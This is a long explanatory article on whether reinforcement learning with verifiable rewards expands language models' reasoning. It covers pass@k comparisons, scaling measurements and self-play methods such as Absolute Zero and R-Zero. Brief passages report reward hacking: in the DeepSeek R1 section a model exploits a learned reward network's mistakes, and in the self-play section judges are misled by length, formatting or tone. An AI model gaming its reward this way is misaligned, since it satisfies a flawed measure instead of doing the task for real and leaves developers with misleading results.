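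$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\,1 - (1-p(x))^k\,\big]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems a model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is about 99%, because the chance of failing 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or less than 1%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to 0, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far better for someone who needs one good answer, but worse for someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically.

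*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in sizes from 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

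Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. Of the 25 school word problems they checked, 24 had at least one sound solution, as did 5 of the 6 AIME problems. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

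Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR helps a model find its existing reasoning more efficiently but adds nothing fundamentally new. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the score no matter how many attempts were allowed, so the small models could learn abilities that RLVR had not given them.

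The conclusion depends on the number of attempts being realistic. An untrained Go network gives every legal move some probability, so in principle it could play any game that AlphaGo Zero plays. AlphaGo Zero still learned something, because a million random games would not contain a good one. Yue and colleagues accept this point, and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

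Greater reliability can also give a model new abilities on longer tasks. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Training that only made familiar steps more reliable would let the model usually complete a task it had almost always failed. This effect may be small on competition problems because they are short, so testing on them could underestimate the benefit of reliability.

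### Problems gained and problems lost

Three 2026 papers repeated the comparison with other models and tests: Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved before and after training.

| Study | Base model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
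|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | 10.2 → 25.1 | 69.1 → 68.3 (256) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 (256) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8 → 28.3 | 68.3 → 66.8 (256) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 (1,024) |

In the three mathematics rows, training greatly improved the score on the first attempt but barely changed the score at 256 attempts. The small drop Zhou reported is about as large as the variation between training runs. Cheng and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts and often found that the trained model scored lower than the base model, especially in mathematics.

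By contrast, training on mathematics alone raised both scores on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. This fits the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL*, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the evidence, including their own, that large gains mostly appear where the base model starts with low coverage.

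The number of problems a model can solve can also stay steady while it gains some and loses others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during ordinary RLVR. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the loss of other problems increasingly offset these gains. The researchers then grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, and trained on one group at a time. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. Presumably the model solves some of the problems with no successes in later attempts, which gives it something new to learn. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't show that a model gained no new abilities.

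Zhou suggests that the losses occur because a model may lose rare solutions before they earn any reward. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no success, and training on easier problems meanwhile changes the same weights. The losses should then fall mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. In a separate test on 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points on the problems in this range.

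As a remedy, Zhou also tried ignoring the reward for any training problem that the base model had failed eight times, and penalising the model for moving away from the base model's answers. This raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, both higher than with ordinary RLVR. It made almost no difference on problems the base model couldn't solve. The experiment covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the losses are an avoidable side effect of the training method.

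### Changing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's solutions, which pass@k doesn't measure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same unfinished solution. When the models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model generated the token.

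The models disagreed at only about 4% of tokens, yet this combination reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues then tested simpler changes to the base model:

| How the solution was produced | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
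| Trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain, so at least that part came from an ability the base model already had. Most of the gain came from later choices. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, but adding the word by rule made the results much worse. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and no fixed rule they tried reproduced the benefit of these changes.

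Four percent of an average 6,200-token solution is about 250 choices. Each one also affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and solutions became almost twice as long. So the base model can carry out most of a good solution but lacks the ability to choose well at certain points. Whether that ability counts as new is partly a matter of definition, but it did come from reinforcement learning, since the base model's own top choices at the same points gave only a small improvement.

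The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's choices are therefore useful even on problems it rarely solves alone. Zhang and colleagues note that this does not prove that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

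Cheng and colleagues compared whole strategies instead of tokens. They collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from both the base model and the trained model, and used a language model to sort them by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach missing from the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is faster. This suggests a new approach but doesn't prove it, because an approach that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

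### Moving the limit with a teacher

If problems that always fail teach nothing, a model needs some other way to get its first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model. They point out that a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. With $G$ independent attempts and a success rate of $p$, the probability of that is

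$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight attempts, $q$ is about 8% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time and 57% if it solves it 10% of the time. A small increase in the model's success rate can therefore make a problem learnable through reinforcement learning.

Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers to every training problem to find the problems near the limit of the model's ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student trained on those solutions. The student then trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit its current level. This adjusts the difficulty as the model improves, as playing a matched opponent does in Go. Letting models set their own problems can also do this.

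Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 test problems that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts were now solved, while 38 previously solved problems no longer were. But the models had outside help from a few dozen teacher solutions. Cai and colleagues also don't report results for the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

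Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20% for its base version. Part of the improvement may come from correcting a problem in the test conditions that had lowered the models' scores. The result shows that the limit can move but is weak evidence that reward alone can move it.

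### Whether the gains spread

The second version of the claim also assumes that gains spread from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on programming, planning, knowledge and general tasks. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else.

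They explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across many training problems. Performance on a task the language model never practised therefore improves if the task needs those strategies, and falls if it needs ones that training has suppressed. This account fits both the gain on BoxNet and the losses elsewhere, but it can't yet predict which tasks will benefit.

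Training on worked solutions caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics after training on solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen, which presumably had more in common with that larger model, got worse at many tasks but improved on some that required knowledge or planning. Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model learns from its own solutions, which are close to how it normally writes.

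Training can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its written reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. Where this dependence ended up very low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well. The model had apparently learned shortcuts for those puzzles, which are unlikely to help with others. But on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the answer came to depend more on the reasoning.

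DeepSeek's researchers found that gains in reasoning carried over only partly to everyday requests. To make R1, the successor to R1-Zero, they first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning tasks. The reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests that compare models' answers to ordinary requests, one score rose from 50.1% to 55.8% and the other fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

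A later stage added rewards for answers to ordinary requests and raised the first of these scores from 62.1% to 87.6%. No verifier can check such answers, so the researchers trained another network to predict which answers a language model judge would prefer. They used this reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led the model to exploit the network's mistakes. The gains on ordinary requests came mostly from the examples and rewards added for those requests, and little from reasoning practice.

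R1 also improved little over DeepSeek's earlier model on software engineering tasks. The researchers could check the results automatically, but each check took so long that they did little reinforcement learning on these tasks.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and several trained them for 200 to 1,000 steps. The comparison requires both the base model and the trained one, and hundreds of attempts at each problem, so it is much easier with small models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights and trained for far longer, but its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is a gain in pass@1, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

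A larger base model could change the result in either direction. It would solve more problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups of attempts would fail completely and reinforcement learning would have more successes to learn from. But more of what it learned would then count as something the base model could already do. Longer training gives rare solutions more time to earn a reward, but it also gives others more time to disappear. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 attempts to 32, the trained model improved slightly at large $k$ but still did worse than its base model. They left open whether much more training would reverse this.

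Developers of frontier systems can also combine methods that these experiments test separately, such as solutions from stronger models, problems chosen to match the model's level, and protection for rare solutions. The small-model results are a good reason not to assume that RLVR alone creates new abilities, but they don't set a limit on what such combinations can do.

Nearly all of the experiments also leave out a likely source of new ability, which is interaction with an environment. The model writes a complete solution and learns only whether it was right, so it must otherwise rely on what it already knows. An agent that runs code, reads the error and tries again gets new information at every step. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may be one reason their models discovered so little.

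## Measurements of how performance grows with computing power

Whether reinforcement learning can lead to general intelligence depends on how its performance changes when developers use thousands of times as much computing power as most of the pass@k experiments did. Today's modest gains could become large if performance keeps rising, but they may be most of what the method can offer if performance levels off early. Researchers study this by training systems with different amounts of computation, fitting a curve to the results, and checking whether the curve predicts the result of a larger run. Some of the earliest such measurements came from board games.

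### Training and search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Their networks ranged from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Training and testing them all took about 600 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time.

On every board, programs played no better than at random below a certain amount of training, and beyond it the best programs gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation until they reached perfect play. A program with twice as much training as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Strength rose smoothly, although Jones had wondered whether it would jump when a program discovered some key idea. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones. Each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect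 play by about seven, so an 11 × 11 board would need about 50 times as much as a 9 × 9 board if the trend continued.

Jones then varied how many positions the programs searched before each move. Ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, so a program that needed to search 150 positions to reach a certain strength would need to search only about 10. Jones was surprised that the two could substitute for each other so easily, because search during play seemed to take much less computation than training. Jones's eventual explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Training is done once but search is repeated at every move, so the better use of computing power depends on how much the program will be used.

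Neumann and Gros later found a similar relationship between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to Jones's data and accurately predicted the benefit of larger searches.

All these games met the same four conditions as Go. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents without an opponent or search on two video games, the space shooter *Starpilot* and the survival game *Craftax*. The games' own scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers ran pairs of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 241 Elo points in *Starpilot* and 224 in *Craftax*.

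These trends predicted the rating well for a run with ten times the computation, but overestimated it by about 80 points in both games at a hundred times. In *Craftax*, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points, roughly half of what the trend predicted. The largest run still raised the best published *Craftax* score from 20.6% to 54.0%, though it used about 34 times as much play as the previous record holder.

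*Craftax* agents first learned to fight enemies, then mostly stopped fighting once they learned to reach a dungeon, which earned more reward. During that change, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one. Such changes depend on each game's reward structure, so Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law fits every environment. An agent's rating can also rise while it loses a skill.

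### ScaleRL and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of this kind on language models. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the longest run. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training, and the researchers recorded the share of correct attempts. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

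$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of correct attempts after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the share before reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of computation that produces half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose that $R_0$ is 0.2, $A$ is 0.6 and $B$ is 1. At $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the model's success rate is 0.40. Tripling the computation raises this to 0.50, but tripling it again raises it only to 0.56. If $B$ were 2, the model would already reach 0.56 at three times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, but the ceiling $A$ would still be 0.6. Because a method can be more efficient without having a higher ceiling, researchers have to measure efficiency and the ceiling separately.

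The choice of formula for converting rewards into changes to the weights raised the ceiling, as did calculating the model's final layer more precisely. The copies of the model that wrote solutions ran on different software from the copies that learned from them, so the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The extra precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, but both slowed early progress, so a short test would have favoured the worse option. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

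Other choices, such as how training averaged the loss over tokens and rescaled the advantages, mainly affected efficiency. The copies of the model that wrote solutions received new weights as soon as these were ready, which reduced idle time and let the model approach a similar ceiling sooner.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most of these changes, including going back to the earlier formula for converting rewards, hardly moved the ceiling. A choice may matter much less in a strong method than in a weak one. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

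The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. This is useful for planning, but it tests the curve over only one doubling. The formula assumes that returns eventually run out, and the ceiling it gives is for one model and one set of problems, which were reused many times in training. New or harder problems might raise that ceiling.

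### Straight lines that may bend

A run has to be very long before its ceiling becomes visible. Several groups in 2026 therefore fitted a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount:

$$R(C) = R_{\mathrm{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen reference amount of computation, $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain per tenfold increase. The example above shows the danger of extending such a line. A straight line can fit the first three points in this table perfectly:

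| Computation, relative to $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The first three points are not enough to tell which formula is right. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs and then trained for 150 more, almost doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming problems levelled off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for programming and planning tests.

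The public evidence on language models mostly covers a doubling of computation, but the claim about general intelligence depends on returns continuing far beyond that. Outside researchers may struggle to extend the measurements. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete training of this kind at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs.

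### Dividing the budget between text and reward

Developers also have to decide how much computation to use for pretraining, the training on human-made text that produces a base model. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this choice in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Their networks first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning.

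Networks that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more human games improved faster. As the total computing budget grew, so did the best share to use for reinforcement learning, rising from 5% to 32% for a network with 20 million weights. A smaller test with a language model and mathematics problems showed the same benefits of longer pretraining. These results favour the second version of the claim, in which human data and reward work together, although no network in the experiment started from random weights.

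Reinforcement learning helped less when the network had 16 attempts per puzzle, and extra pretraining often helped more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that the network had given less than a 5% chance, but it also raised the probability of some wrong ones. Shen and colleagues think this explains why the first attempt improved more than the best of 16.

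Reinforcement learning's best share of training compute may not always grow with the total budget. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), it first rises with the budget and then falls. In practice, developers have greatly increased the share they use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the amount used for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), in which developers report the energy use of their own models, puts reinforcement learning at about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used more compute for post-training its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

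These percentages are only roughly comparable. The research group Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a processor's capacity and pretraining 15–35%, because writing solutions token by token in reinforcement learning keeps the hardware less busy. Reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours therefore tends to overstate its share of the arithmetic.

### The objection that the method is inefficient

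In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this growth could not continue for long. OpenAI had published two charts of the accuracy of its first reasoning model, o1, on AIME problems. In one, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from roughly 33% to 66%. In the other, 100 times as much computation at answer time raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. At the first chart's rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for the later model o3 showed a similar slope. Ord connected the poor return to how little information each rollout provides.

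Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because so little was being spent on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Based on a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, Ord thought that the model had already reached that point and that other companies were not far behind. Further gains would then have to come mainly from letting models think longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

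Ord also estimated how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times as much pretraining. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord assumed that 1,000 times as much thinking would have the same effect, and concluded that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold. But Jones found that 15 times as much thinking could replace 10 times as much training, so replacing 100 times as much would take only 225 times as much thinking. By Ord's rule, reinforcement learning would then have to grow about 50,000-fold. That is still far too expensive once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on this ratio, which Jones measured in Hex.

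Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are limited, since OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. Reinforcement learning also makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, so the benefit of training on those tasks cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of thinking.

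The cost of reasoning may also fall. A model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while one from December 2025 used 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the smaller models that account for much of the saving.

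Newer figures support part of this reply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Ord had estimated about 10<sup>25</sup> for pretraining the leading models of 2025. Progress continued without anything like a millionfold increase in computation. Ord's calculation may be right for a fixed method, but developers kept changing their methods.

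Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Models can therefore improve without better pretraining. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were reasoning models that could think at length before answering, so the scores do not separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking.

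Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever did in training. Jones's Hex programs trained with searches of 64 positions and also benefited from larger ones, but they had the exact rules of the game to search with. If language models can do this reliably, developers could train them on tasks that take hours and use them on tasks that take weeks, which would reduce the need for long trials in training. Tillman describes the ability as recent and says that AI companies are still learning to master it.

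## Attempts at self-play with language models

Extra computing power helps reinforcement learning only while the model still has problems it can learn from. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL runs, for example, had to reuse the same problems many times. New material is expensive, and *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments.

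AlphaGo Zero never ran short of useful training games, because its opponent improved with it. A mathematics problem has no opponent, so researchers use a proposer to write problems and a solver to attempt them. One language model plays both roles under different instructions, or two copies of it take one role each. The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer is rewarded for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, which are also the only problems a model can learn from under GRPO. If the proposer were rewarded more whenever the solver failed, it would learn to write impossible problems.

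### One cycle of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, built around short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces from it. The solver sees two of these and has to supply the third.

A cycle begins with the model acting as proposer, prompted with a few of its own earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. Suppose it writes a program that reverses a word and removes the vowels, and chooses "planet" as the input. A code executor runs the program and gets "tnlp". The executor rejects the proposal if the program crashes, uses packages that could do damage, or gives a different output on a second run. Running the program produces the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

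The same model then acts as solver. In the first two kinds of problem, it is given the program and either the input "planet", from which it must predict the output "tnlp", or the output "tnlp", for which it must find an input. The executor checks a proposed input by running the program on it, so "plnt" is also correct because it produces the same output as "planet". For the third kind, the proposer takes a stored program and writes several new inputs and a short description. The solver receives the description and half of the input–output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the other half.

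If $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate over several attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it gets right in six earns 0.25. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver can solve, but only rarely. The rewards for both roles update the same weights, and the new problem is added to the store for later cycles. The store began with problems that the model wrote after seeing a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

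This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8, and the coding version's average from 40.2 to 50.4. The coding version gained 15.2 points in mathematics without practising any mathematics problems, while two other models trained from it on human-written programming problems gained only about 4. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7, so self-play improved the base model only about as much as ordinary further training does.

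Training the proposer helped less than one would expect from the design. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the 7B base model still averaged 45.4. Hiding the earlier problems from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8, probably because the new problems were less varied.

New problems seem to matter more in software repair. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model plants bugs in existing software and learns to fix them, and its failed repairs become the starting point for harder bugs. Training only on bugs from earlier rounds gave worse results. The model also needed careful instructions for planting bugs, because simple instructions led it to make superficial one-line changes.

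### When the model votes on the answers

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore did without the executor. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. Another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label that its later attempts have to match. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger earns

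$$1 - 2\,\lvert \hat p - \tfrac12 \rvert$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree.

But the majority answer is least reliable on these questions. If three of ten answers are correct, five share the same mistake, and two are wrong in other ways, the shared mistake becomes the label. Training then makes that mistake more common and the correct answer rarer.

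Huang and colleagues used two stronger models to check the labels. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B and the model's average score on mathematics tests.

| Round | Mathematics score | Labels correct, GPT-4o's check (%) | Labels correct, Gemini's check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79 | 71 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63 | 49 |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42 |

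Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. The two checkers gave different figures for the share of correct labels, but both showed it falling steadily. Larger models improved for longer: the model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, the 1.7-billion model after two, and the 4-billion model after three. Wrong labels probably don't fully explain why the models got worse, because the smallest began to decline after a round in which 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model's work less varied and strengthens its biases.

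Even so, the self-made questions were useful for a while. At its best, the model did about as well as one trained on human-labelled problems, and training on those problems after self-play raised the score to 51.3. Training the Challenger also helped, as the score was only 44.4 without it, according to the *R-Zero* project page.

Other methods that rely on a model's own labels also level off. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on answers it had labelled itself. The model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or lowered it.

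Writing and conversation are harder still, because there is often no single answer to vote on and a model has to judge quality. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could make the worse answer look better. Without explicit criteria, the judges preferred the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. With criteria, they preferred it 64% to 84% of the time. The examples were deliberately misleading, but reinforcement learning tends to find such weaknesses anyway, because it rewards any answer the judge wrongly prefers.

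### Problems that become too similar

A proposer can also keep returning to the same few ideas. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions and found that it fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. Variety later recovered, mainly because the questions had become much longer, which apparently also made them harder. *R-Diverse* points out that such methods compare questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can cycle through the same types from one round to the next.

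Much stronger models have this problem too. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several of them to write 1,000 problems without giving any examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds the problems included. GPT-5.5 produced the equivalent of about 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4 about 12. Prompts based on a whole collection of human-written tasks raised the figure to 29.

R-Few, a method from Yu, Liang and colleagues, guides self-play with a small amount of human data, either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The Challenger sees up to five of these questions each time it writes a new one, and the Solver trains on both human and generated questions of medium difficulty. In their tests of mathematics and general reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7 after R-Zero and 56.7 after R-Few with 5% of the human data. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0. With the smaller Qwen3-4B,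 R-Few scored only 50.7, compared with 54.3 for training on the full collection.

The length and variety of R-Few's questions stayed stable. Its scores still levelled off, though later than R-Zero's. Even 5% of the collection is about 11,600 questions.

### Language models as opponents

Games again provide a real opponent and an exact result. *SPIRAL* (2025) has a language model play both sides of three zero-sum text games: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with hidden information, and a negotiation over resources. An equilibrium strategy guarantees something only about play in the game itself, so any benefit to mathematics or other reasoning has to be tested separately.

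*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of games by having a language model write new ones inside fixed templates. The model sets the rules for legal moves and winning, but cannot change the code that assigns rewards or hides information. A second model then programs the same game from its written description, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This process produced 26 new games. Together with the three originals, they yielded 336 checked variants in rules, size and notation.

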